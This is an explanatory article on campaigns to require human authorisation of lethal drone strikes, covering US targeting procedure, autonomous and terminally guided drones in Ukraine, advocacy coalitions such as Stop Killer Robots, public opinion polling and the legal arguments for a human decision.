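# Campaigns for mandatory human authorisation of lethal drone strikes

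## How a drone strike is authorised today

An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. It is flown by a person over a radio or satellite link, by its own software, or by both. The best-known type is the large American aircraft that circles for hours and fires missiles. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have added millions of smaller ones, many of which fly once and explode on the target.

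Some campaigners want the law to forbid armed drones from carrying out planned lethal attacks without human authorisation. This means that an identified person must decide, before anyone uses force, that a specific attack may go ahead. Many campaigners prefer a broader standard, meaningful human control, but they still dispute exactly what it requires. The demand has become more urgent in 2026 because armies are now testing AI-guided drones in real wars, which is why Gordon (2026) called for limits on them in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*. Judging the demand requires some knowledge of how armed forces approve strikes now. The best-known drones already comply with the rule on one interpretation, but most of their strikes would fall outside it on another.

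### One strike, from finding the target to assessing the damage

The American procedure for the MQ-9 Reaper is well documented. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force feature from the years when the older MQ-1 Predator still flew, follows a strike through the people who carry it out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on choosing and attacking targets, divides the same work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Both documents are some years old, so ranks and thresholds may have changed since.

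A drone crew is two people, often in a cockpit in the United States. The pilot, an officer, commands the aircraft and fires its missiles. The sensor operator, an enlisted specialist, works the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law* (Weizmann, 2013) describes how analysts support the crew in real time by reading imagery and intercepted signals. More than one person can pilot the aircraft during a flight. Under an agreement between the US and British air forces, which the UK government released, one team launches an MQ-9 and flies it until it hands control to the mission crew.

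In the find step, the crew or a separate sensor detects a person or object that might be a target. Crews may watch the same people for long periods to judge whether they are militants, which is called pattern-of-life analysis. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, an article on the mental toll of the work, describes how familiar the people on the screen become. To fix the target, the crew and analysts confirm its identity and exact location, and estimate how long it will be possible to attack it. Then they track it. If they lose it, they usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

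The decision comes in the fourth step, which the manual calls "target". In the strike that Thompson describes, the crew notifies a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air attacks for troops on the ground. The controller takes the matter to the ground force commander. A targeting specialist estimates the likely damage to civilians and their property, and a judge advocate, a military lawyer, checks whether the attack is lawful. If the commander is satisfied, he must still seek approval from the first one-star general in his chain of command.

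The lawyer's questions come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Weizmann sets out the duties that bear on a drone strike:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
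- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, get more information in case of doubt, and choose the timing, weapon and direction of attack with a view to sparing civilians.

Weizmann notes that fewer precautions are "feasible" when a target appears suddenly and there is little time to react. The duties bind the operators and the state or armed group behind them, but as she describes them, they do not require a person of any particular rank to approve each attack. Campaigners want to add that requirement.

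Once the general approves, the order goes back down the chain of command. The controller gives the crew an attack briefing, the pilot tells the sensor operator how the missile will be delivered, the controller gives clearance, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator then holds the laser on the target until the missile hits. Before release, the controller can call an abort, and the crew resets. After release, the sensor operator can still divert the missile by moving the laser to a spot where nobody will be hurt. The crew then stays overhead to assess the damage. The process from identification to strike takes from a few minutes to several hours.

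### The person who fires and the person who authorises

In this chain the pilot chooses and releases the weapon, but a general elsewhere has authorised the attack. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region, normally set the criteria for "sensitive" targets, such as a high probability of civilian harm or political fallout. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff procedure, if staff expect the harm from an attack to exceed those criteria, they refer the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President. For strikes outside declared war zones, Obama-era guidance required near certainty about the target's identity and near certainty that no non-combatant would be harmed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released*. U.S. Africa Command still describes its own strikes in similar terms, saying it will not engage without near certainty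 that the target is the intended one.

Approval can also come long before the strike. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a period under Obama when the president's approval of a target gave the military's Joint Special Operations Command 60 days to hit it, with the strike itself as a separate step. A president who approves a target weeks ahead cannot know who will be nearby when the strike happens.

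"A human pilot must authorise every strike" can mean two different rules. A pilot's rule would forbid any weapon release without the consent of the person at the controls. A commander's rule would require a decision from whoever holds approval authority, but would leave open who or what then flies the aircraft. A Reaper strike satisfies something close to both, but other strikes may not. If a general approved an attack on a particular bunker and sent a self-flying drone to carry it out, the strike would meet the commander's rule but break the pilot's. If a soldier flying a small quadcopter spotted a vehicle and decided on his own to fly the drone into it, he would meet the pilot's rule even though no lawyer or general had looked at the target.

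The commander and the crew may also have different information. The commander has the damage estimate and the legal advice. The crew has been watching the place, perhaps for hours, and will be the first to see a child walk into the frame. If a law requires only that "a human" authorise the strike, the armed forces can decide whether that person needs the commander's information or the crew's.

A rule for drones alone would also be somewhat unusual in American practice, because the approval chain described above would be much the same for a crewed jet. In a letter that Manes (2010) filed in court, Defense Department lawyer Mark Herrington wrote that weapons from drones "are treated identically to weapons fired by other aircraft". Thompson's interviewees made the same point about close air support.

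### What "planned" would cover

The word "planned" in the demand needs to be read as carefully as the word "human", because American doctrine classifies attacks by timing. Deliberate targeting deals with targets known early enough to plan for. Dynamic targeting deals with those that are found, or become worth attacking, during the current operation, usually the current 24 hours. The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* introduced these names in place of the plainer terms "planned" and "immediate". The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones, since there is often time to plan an attack on a moving target.

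The 2018 manual then splits each category in two, and the middle cases are awkward for anyone drafting a law.

| Kind of target | What staff have done beforehand | How the attack runs | Does "planned" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Chosen the target and the time | Deliberate | Yes |
| On-call | Chosen the target and the action, but no time | Planned deliberately, normally carried out dynamically | Yes in doctrine, arguable in ordinary speech |
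| Unscheduled | Listed the target, but not selected it for the current cycle | Dynamic | No in doctrine, though staff already know the target |
| Unanticipated | Nothing, because they did not know of it or expect it there | Dynamic | No |

The major who explained the process to Thompson said that most of his wing's strikes were dynamic. A law that used "planned" in the military sense would not cover most of that wing's strikes, including the one described above. A general would still have approved them under existing procedure, but the law would not have required it.

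A law confined to planned strikes would omit the attacks that are checked least beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to planned and dynamic targets, but accept that staff may not study a dynamic target in as much detail before the attack. The law would therefore cover only the strikes that lawyers and analysts have already had the most time to review. A drafter could avoid this by defining "planned" to include any attack that someone decides on before the weapon is released, but that definition would cover nearly every attack, so the word would exclude very little.

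When a strike is planned far ahead, the information behind it can be out of date by the time of the attack. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) mentions Israeli systems that "bank" targets in advance. A banked target is planned by any definition, but a family may have returned to the house next door since it was banked. For this reason, under American doctrine, staff confirm and validate earlier decisions again just before the attack.

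### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons classify systems by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and attacking. The standard example of a system with a human in the loop is the Reaper drone, which does not attack until a person approves.

When humans are out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks a target and no person can intervene. The most likely current example among aircraft is the V2U, a Russian attack drone with an Nvidia computer on board. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us concluded that the drone can select and attack targets by itself after launch. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that the variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so nobody could have called them off.

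In the middle position, known as human on the loop, the software chooses and attacks targets, and a supervisor can stop it. Clear examples among aircraft are harder to document. An earlier V2U with a working radio would qualify if its operator could see what it was about to hit and call off the attack in time.

Governments use the phrase "human control" for more than one of these arrangements. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian Defence Ministry guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final attack, which keeps a human in the loop. She reports that Russia considers a system under human control if people can set its parameters or switch it off, even if no one checks each strike beforehand.

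The categories also describe stages of a flight better than whole aircraft. A drone can take off under full human control and end its flight with nobody able to send it commands, as many of the newer drones in Ukraine do.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target using live video from its camera. If jamming breaks the radio link, the drone crashes or misses. With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself over the last stretch, so it can still reach the target if the link is lost.

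VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* retells one such attack near the village of Borysivka, on the Russian border. A reconnaissance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots tried to hit them with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both drones down. A third pilot, Lipa, flew a semi-autonomous quadcopter called Bumblebee. His navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa said "locked" and flipped a switch that gave control to the software. The drone dived, lost contact with both men near the ground, kept the target in frame and exploded against the outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

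In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that the drone's computer compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand, then adjusts the motors or control surfaces to fly the drone at whatever matches. He added that the computer does not understand the situation as an operator would.

One package that McAuliffe describes takes over from the pilot for the final 500 metres. At an illustrative speed of 100 km/h, the drone would cover that distance in 18 seconds. Lipa and his navigator had picked the warehouse and checked it, so on most readings a human authorised that strike, but they gave up the chance to change their minds. A pilot who has lost the link cannot divert the drone, whereas a Reaper's sensor operator can still steer a missile away from a passer-by after launch.

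With loitering munitions, the last human decision can come much earlier. Such a drone flies to an area, circles while its sensors search for a target, and destroys itself in the strike. If the link holds and an operator picks the target from the video, the last decision comes seconds before impact, but if the software picks the target, the last decision is the choice of area. An expert whom UNN interviewed described a version in which the operator guides the drone to where the target should be and, if contact then fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target itself. He expected operators to remain necessary, because a drone that flew 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. At 150 km/h, again only for illustration, that flight would last 80 minutes, so an attack authorised at launch would be based on information more than an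 hour old by the time of the strike.

Some of Russia's Gerans, long-range drones derived from the Iranian Shahed-136, carry seekers that let the onboard computer steer the final phase of flight after a human has selected the target, according to McAuliffe. Although a human chooses the target, that choice may be hours old when the drone strikes.

### Confirmed use and claims in 2026

Both sides in the war in Ukraine regularly use terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself through the last part of an attack after a human has picked the target. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (April 2026) summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to that summary, one firm was mass-producing a guidance module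 for $50 to $100, and target-recognition software worked at about one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. The makers of the Bumblebee drone counted more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, also reports that both armies use drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone.

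AI-enhanced drones are still a minority. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024 and produced about two million drones of all kinds that year, a ratio of roughly one to 200. There are no reliable current totals, but McAuliffe puts the share at a small percentage.

The evidence is thinner for drones that choose their own targets, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, said that a Russian drone called the MS001 finds and strikes targets without outside commands. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported this as an allegation. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that selected targets with no link to a pilot, though nobody yet mass-produces it. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that ten autonomous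 quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they met, killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeated that account with the caveat "if true". McAuliffe also doubts it, because it is unclear that the drones selected anything if their makers had pre-programmed them.

The CSIS report found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and engage targets independently. The strongest evidence against that finding is a later strike, on 6 July 2026, in which a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software had then chosen the target, probably propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get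 round a neighbouring building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

Several outlets carried the story, but they all relay a single New York Times investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* gives the caveats most fully. Missing antennas are not proof on their own, since a drone can follow a pre-set route without them. Investigators found better evidence on an unencrypted module, which held terrain images and code for recognising particular objects. But the Nvidia computers the journalists saw were in two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, so part of the case for this drone rests on its resemblance to others. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian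 system, if the findings hold up. That seems fair, as the claim is probable but not yet settled.

Even on the Ukrainian account, a person aimed the drone at that petrol station, so McAuliffe calls the attack partially autonomous. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions fit the facts, because whoever sent the drone had authorised an attack on the station in the ordinary sense, but no one had approved the particular object the software picked or checked who was standing beside it.

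## Who campaigns for human authorisation and what they ask for

Academics were worrying about strikes like the one in Zaporizhzhia nearly twenty years before it happened. In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Around the same time, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey began warning in the press that armed forces were moving towards machines that decide whom to kill. In 2009 Sparrow, Sharkey and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small body of scientists, philosophers and lawyers.

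ICRAC had expertise but, unlike Human Rights Watch, no experience of getting a weapon banned. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, Human Rights Watch chairs the campaigns behind the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and in 1995 it helped to secure a pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers. The laser ban was the obvious precedent for banning a weapon that hardly existed yet. Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. A month later Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The coalition launched publicly in 2013.

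Stop Killer Robots has grown steadily since. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), the coalition counted more than 250 member organisations and academic partners in 70 countries as of June 2024. It now claims more than 300 in over 75 countries. A twelve-member steering committee makes the main decisions. It includes Amnesty International, ICRAC, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the Buddhist association Soka Gakkai International and Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons law. Several of the other committee members came out of the landmine campaign.

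The coalition's aim has also changed. An older version of Stop Killer Robots' *About us* page described a group "working to ban fully autonomous weapons". The coalition now wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, a combination the International Committee of the Red Cross also favours. This position is harder to sum up in a slogan, and it accepts that some weapons may pick their own targets under certain conditions.

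### What each group asks for

None of the groups described here makes human approval of every strike its central demand. The large organisations want meaningful human control, which is stricter than strike-by-strike approval in one respect and looser in another. The groups that campaign specifically on drones mostly want fewer drone strikes, or none, regardless of who approves them.

The fullest statement of the first position is Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*. The coalition's treaty would apply to weapons that detect a target and attack it on the basis of sensor readings "rather than an immediate human command". After a person activates such a weapon, there is a period in which it can attack without further approval, and the sensors settle exactly what it hits, where and when. Within that category the treaty would do three things:

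- It would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. The coalition's examples are weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and weapons whose mission (the time, the place, the type of target) could change without human approval.
- It would ban weapons that use sensors to target people, even when a human controls them.
- It would require users of all other autonomous weapons to understand how the weapon works and the particular setting in which they mean to use it, so that they can predict its effects.

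The strikes in the previous section show how the treaty differs from an authorisation rule. A Reaper strike falls outside the treaty because a person gives the command. Lipa's attack on the warehouse probably does too, since he and his navigator chose the building and the software only steered the drone. The drone at the petrol station falls within the treaty if Ukrainian investigators are right that the software picked the target. It is less clear whether the treaty would ban that drone. Someone had apparently confined it to one petrol station, and its likely target was a set of propane tanks, so Russia could argue that the treaty should regulate it rather than ban it. The coalition could answer that an operator who cannot tell who is standing beside the tanks does not understand the setting.

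The coalition's treaty would be stricter than an authorisation rule on attacks against people. If a general approved an attack on a named militant and sent a drone to find him by face recognition, a law that required only an identified person's decision beforehand might permit it. The treaty would forbid it, however carefully the general had thought about it. The treaty would be more lenient than an authorisation rule on attacks against vehicles, radars and buildings, because a drone could choose among them without anyone approving each attack, provided its users had set tight enough limits.

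Human Rights Watch (2022) asked for much the same thing in a statement on US policy, calling for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and to ensure that nobody uses other weapons without such control. It had already prepared a list of treaty elements with the Harvard clinic, which the coalition published in November 2019. Bonnie Docherty, who works for both institutions, set out the case for these elements in a book chapter, *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*. She argued that only a legally binding instrument would deal adequately with the problems these weapons raise under the law of armed conflict.

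Amnesty International's wording has come closer to a demand for authorisation. When it backed the campaign in 2018, the stated aim was to prohibit taking humans "out of the loop" in targeting and attack decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*. Taken literally, even that would allow a human on the loop, who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it.

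Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. The institute's best-known contribution is a 2015 open letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, that asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Limiting the ban to offensive weapons would still allow automatic defences against missiles. More recently, Tegmark complained that governments had agreed merely to talk about the weapons "for the 14th year", the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

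Religious bodies are on both sides of the campaign's internal argument. Soka Gakkai International sits on the coalition's steering committee and so supports the treaty. Pope Leo XIV has urged governments to rein in AI weapons before they become too common to regulate easily. As the Associated Press described it, his appeal did not include a rule on who approves a given strike. British Quakers and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi have focused much of their effort on drones that people fly by remote control.

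The Drone Campaign Network was an alliance of 19 British organisations when Cole (2016) set out its programme in *Drone Wars*. The network wanted Britain to ban any use of armed drones that did not fully comply with international law, ban targeted killing and "kill lists", and stop helping other countries with unlawful strikes. It also asked for independent investigation of civilian deaths, tighter export controls, and publication in every case of the legal and factual grounds for targeting someone in a counter-terrorism operation. It did not ask for a requirement that a human approve strikes. Britain's Reaper crews were already doing so, and the campaigners objected to some of the strikes those crews approved.

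Drone Wars UK, a member of the network, goes further. Its stated aim in *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims* is to reduce the harm from armed drones "and eventually end" their use. In the meantime, the group wants parliamentary control over where Britain deploys them. This would be a kind of human authorisation, but legislators deciding whether to send drones to a country at all differs greatly from an officer approving a missile.

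### Whether to ban armed drones altogether

These groups differ most over remotely piloted drones, whose strikes a human already approves. Some campaigners want armed drones banned outright. Common Dreams' *Campaign for a Global Ban on Weaponized Drones* (2023) proposes a treaty modelled on the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Its supporters worry that armed drones could become autonomous, and they declare solidarity with the campaign against killer robots, but their treaty would ban a weaponised drone even if a person controlled it from take-off to impact.

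Campaigners have a good deal of evidence that a human decision does not make a strike acceptable. Cole cites a New York Times account, based on interviews with Obama's advisers, in which the president himself approved each name added to the American kill list. Reprieve's *What are drones?* states that pilots in Nevada fly the aircraft, and still describes the result as a global programme of assassinations. Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Military drones* describes a strike that kills only its intended victim as a death penalty without a trial.

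Cole also describes a strike in Yemen on 2 September 2012. Villagers were riding home from the regional capital in a Toyota that served as a shuttle bus, while an American drone was looking for an al-Qaeda militant in the area. A missile hit the vehicle and killed twelve of them, including two children. Nobody outside the American government knows whether the intelligence was wrong or something simpler failed. Press reports first described the dead as extremists, and officials later admitted a mistake. Nothing in the account suggests that a machine chose the target.

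The abolitionists' larger argument is that governments will go to war more often if they can strike without risking their own soldiers, because they will strike in places where they would never have sent a crewed jet. Cole's main example is Pakistan, where the United States carried out just over 400 strikes, all of them with drones. The argument also has some support from military sources. Stanley McChrystal, who had commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, said in 2015 that drones could lower the threshold for lethal force, and a British defence ministry paper made a similar prediction about remote and automated systems.

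A related fear is that an approval rule would make matters worse by making remote killing respectable. Cole raised a similar concern in 2016, after Parliament's human rights committee recommended clearer legal grounds and independent oversight for targeted killing. He called the recommendations a good first step, but warned campaigners against supporting procedures that "normalise extra-judicial drone killing", because he wanted drone killing of this kind banned. A human-authorisation law invites the same objection, since a government that complied with it could describe any strike as properly authorised, and the public might take that to mean the strike was lawful.

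Other campaigners, such as Article 36, deal with remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons separately. As a member of the coalition's steering committee, Article 36 supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Drones in the Use of Force* (2018), it asked governments to begin a different international process on the acceptable uses of remotely piloted drones. It said the outcome could range from legal prohibitions to a political declaration, and suggested commitments on the scope of military use, surveillance, casualty recording and the rights of victims.

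One reason to treat drones and autonomous weapons separately is that it is hard to say what is distinctive about a single drone strike. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, made this point in his preface to *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* (Acheson, Bolton and colleagues, 2017). An F-16 pilot and a drone operator in another country can release the same missile by pressing a button, and Heyns found no easy difference of principle between them. He worried about the cumulative effect of many countries using force this way, which a rule about individual strikes does not address. Autonomous weapons raise an additional problem because the computer takes over the critical decision.

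The groups also have a practical reason for seeking a ban on autonomous weapons rather than remotely piloted drones, though they tend not to press it. The ban on blinding lasers works best as a precedent for weapons that armies do not yet depend on. It might still have suited autonomous weapons in 2013, but it was too late for remotely piloted drones. By Article 36's count, about 24 states had acquired armed drones by 2018, and at least 14 were thought to have carried out strikes with them.

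The two camps overlap. Drone Wars UK wants armed drones abolished and is also a founder member of Stop Killer Robots, because it regards armed drones as a "gateway" to autonomous weapons (*Drone Wars and 'Killer Robots'*). Article 36 makes the related argument that if governments get used to loose rules for today's drones, they may apply the same rules to future weapons. Elizabeth Minor, now head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, co-edited the collection to which Heyns contributed.

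The abolitionists are right that an authorisation rule would not have prevented most of the strikes they have documented, since people approved those. Their fear that the rule would legitimise approved strikes seems weaker. A law can require approval without making every approved strike lawful, and international humanitarian law would still bind the attacker. Politicians might still blur this distinction, so drafters would be wise to state it explicitly in the law.

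### How the campaigns work and what they have achieved

The coalition took its method from the landmine campaign. It assembles many organisations, finds sympathetic governments, and presses for a treaty even if the great powers stay away. Amnesty International UK (2020) offered student activists this history as a reason for optimism, citing the treaties on landmines, cluster bombs, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. In expert letters such as the one of 2015, people who build AI systems warn governments, and their warning is harder to dismiss than the same warning from a peace group.

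Much of the campaigners' diplomacy consists of arguing over drafts. They attend the Geneva meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any state can block a decision. At a consultation in June 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) objected to a proposal to spend two more years on work "towards developing a framework". It called the phrase weak and unambitious and suggested "launch negotiations" instead. It also threatened that states wanting a treaty would leave the forum and write one elsewhere with the campaign's help. They have not yet done so, and the Geneva conference of 2026 again settled on two more years of talks.

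The United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK) belongs to a national coalition seeking the government's support for a treaty, according to its *Campaign to stop killer robots*. The government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop them, but it opposes a new treaty because it considers existing law sufficient. UNA-UK considers that opposition highly problematic and questions how much autonomy the government's own definition would allow.

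Drone Wars UK keeps a public dataset of British drone use, files freedom of information requests and briefs members of Parliament. It has also given evidence to a parliamentary committee on arms exports and organised demonstrations, according to its *Our work*. Cole records ministers' answers to sympathetic MPs. In 2014 Tom Watson asked whether ministers would seek Parliament's approval before deploying armed drones overseas, and a defence minister replied that they had no intention of doing so for "individual items of equipment". When David Anderson asked two years later whether Parliament could debate sending Reapers beyond Iraq and Syria, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, answered "No".

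The campaigns' clearest achievement is that governments discuss the subject at all, and in the campaigners' vocabulary. Stop Killer Robots' *New international law is needed* counts nearly 100 states that have acknowledged the importance of human control over the use of force, and Human Rights Watch has reported that a majority of the CCW's member states want a binding instrument. Both figures come from campaigners. Acknowledging the importance of human control also commits a state to rather little, and even Russia can endorse it by defining it loosely.

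After more than a decade, the coalition has not secured a treaty, and no government has accepted a binding rule because of its campaign in Geneva. This is not obviously the coalition's fault, since either Russia or the United States can block a treaty there for everyone.

The drone groups have achieved less internationally. Acheson, Bolton and Elizabeth Minor wrote in their introduction that efforts to challenge the conventional view of drones had been fragmented and had produced no substantive change in international policy. In their view, this was because officials dismiss campaigners who speak against war itself, while campaigners who stick to the law of armed conflict end up in technical debates that only specialists can follow.

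Campaigners may have had one large success. Cole notes that both the number of American strikes in Pakistan and the rate of civilian casualties fell steeply after 2012, following an international outcry. The timing is consistent with campaigners having had an influence, but the White House was also tightening its own rules in those years, and nobody can say with confidence how much campaigners contributed to that.

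### What the public thinks

Campaigners often claim public support. The best recent evidence on this comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. The study reports average ratings, whereas most polls report the percentages for and against.

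The item closest to the campaigners' concern describes a defence system run by AI that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". It was the least popular of the six items in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. The table compares it with a use in which AI only suggests attacks, and with agreement, also out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

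| Country | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | AI suggests attack options during combat | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.45 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.58 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.83 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 4.93 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 4.93 | 6.14 |
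| Spain | 4.87 | 5.12 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.28 | 5.71 |

In the ninth country, China, the autonomous system was again the least popular use and again scored above the midpoint.

The first and last columns are hard to reconcile. The same publics strongly agree that a machine must never decide who lives, yet they half-heartedly accept a machine that does roughly this. The wording probably explains part of the discrepancy. The item describes a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", with no mention of drones, civilians or even people, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have drawn more moral objections. Many respondents also gave no rating for the autonomous system, about a third in France and nearly a quarter in Britain, while more than 90 per cent in both countries rated the general principle.

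The study's second warning for campaigners is that moral opposition to autonomous killing barely predicted people's answers across all six uses taken together. It did predict answers about the fully autonomous system, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted them about four times as strongly. The survey was conducted at a single point in time, so it cannot show causation. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had the most reason to think about the subject.

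Earlier polls were much more favourable to the campaign. In Ipsos surveys released in 2019 and 2020, more than three in five people opposed the development of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021). Those surveys asked whether people opposed developing a type of weapon, while the later ones asked them to rate how appropriate a battlefield defence was on a seven-point scale. The two sets of polls also covered different countries, so the gap between them is not evidence that opinion has softened.

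All of these questions concern autonomous weapons in general, not approval of each strike. Even in the item that Jungherr and colleagues class as having a human in the loop, respondents read only that the AI makes suggestions, and have to assume that somebody accepts or rejects them. Respondents in Britain and the United States rated the autonomous system about half a point lower than this one, and the gap was smaller in Taiwan, so people seem to prefer having a human involved. But the answers don't show how closely involved they want that human to be. Someone who wants "human control" might accept a commander who approves a list of targets in the morning, or might insist on a pilot watching the screen until the missile lands, and would give the pollster the same answer either way.

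## The arguments for requiring a human decision

Campaigners, and the philosophers they draw on, give four main reasons for requiring a human decision. A person can make legal judgements that software cannot, can be held responsible for a wrongful death, can understand what it means to kill, and can decide not to strike. These reasons affect whether it is enough for a commander to approve a list of targets in the morning, or whether a pilot must watch each target until impact.

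All four arguments appear in Christof Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, was writing about autonomous weapons, and he included many objections to his own arguments. He asked governments for national moratoria but did not ask for a rule that a person approve every strike.

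Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who founded ICRAC with Sparrow and Sharkey, came much closer to that demand. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argued that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force".

### Legal judgement

The argument from legal judgement runs like this:

1. An attack is lawful only if the attacker has distinguished fighters from civilians and judged that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
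2. Both judgements depend on the circumstances of the particular attack, which nobody can fully write into rules beforehand.
3. Machines cannot judge those circumstances as people can.
4. So a person must make both judgements before each attack.

Asaro's best evidence for the second premise is the Red Cross guidance on when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to cause military harm, or to kill, injure or destroy legally protected people or things. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, and the civilian must intend it to help one side in the conflict and hurt another. Suppose a drone's camera shows a villager shooting at militiamen. The scene could look the same from the air whether he is fighting for their enemies or defending his family from men who have come to murder them. The drone may attack him in the first case,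 but in the second he is still a protected civilian, because the guidance excludes self-defence against unlawful violence.

Proportionality is even harder to program. Heyns pointed out that the value of a target changes constantly during a conflict, and that lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith".

The third premise is the most open to challenge because it depends on the state of the technology. Even Heyns thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standard, though one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Defenders of the weapons also compare them with the people who would otherwise decide, and frightened soldiers shoot civilians too. Still, the premise looks sound for the cheap attack drones now flying in Ukraine. According to Hetman,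 their software matches a camera image with stored examples. This may be enough to identify a tank, but not to determine why a man is firing a rifle.

Asaro tries to make a case that does not depend on the current abilities of software. He separates whether a machine could make these decisions well from whether it ought to make them at all. If software ever became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, he would have it advise the soldier, who would still decide. But accuracy could not then justify leaving the decision to the soldier, so Asaro needs another reason.

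Opponents of this argument usually reply that the law binds commanders and states but does not require a human to approve each attack. A commander who knows that a stretch of desert contains only enemy tanks can make both judgements before launch. Heyns reported a compromise of this kind, in which commanders would assess proportionality, at least at first, and leave other parts of the decision to the weapon.

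### Whether the law already requires a human decision

Asaro thinks international humanitarian law already implicitly requires a human decision, and that a treaty would only spell this out. The people who wrote the law assumed that combatants would be human. The law requires combatants to interpret, to consider the loss of life and to show compassion, and in his view no calculation can fulfil a duty to deliberate. A commander can delegate the duty to another responsible person and supervise them, but not to a machine, because a machine is not responsible for anything.

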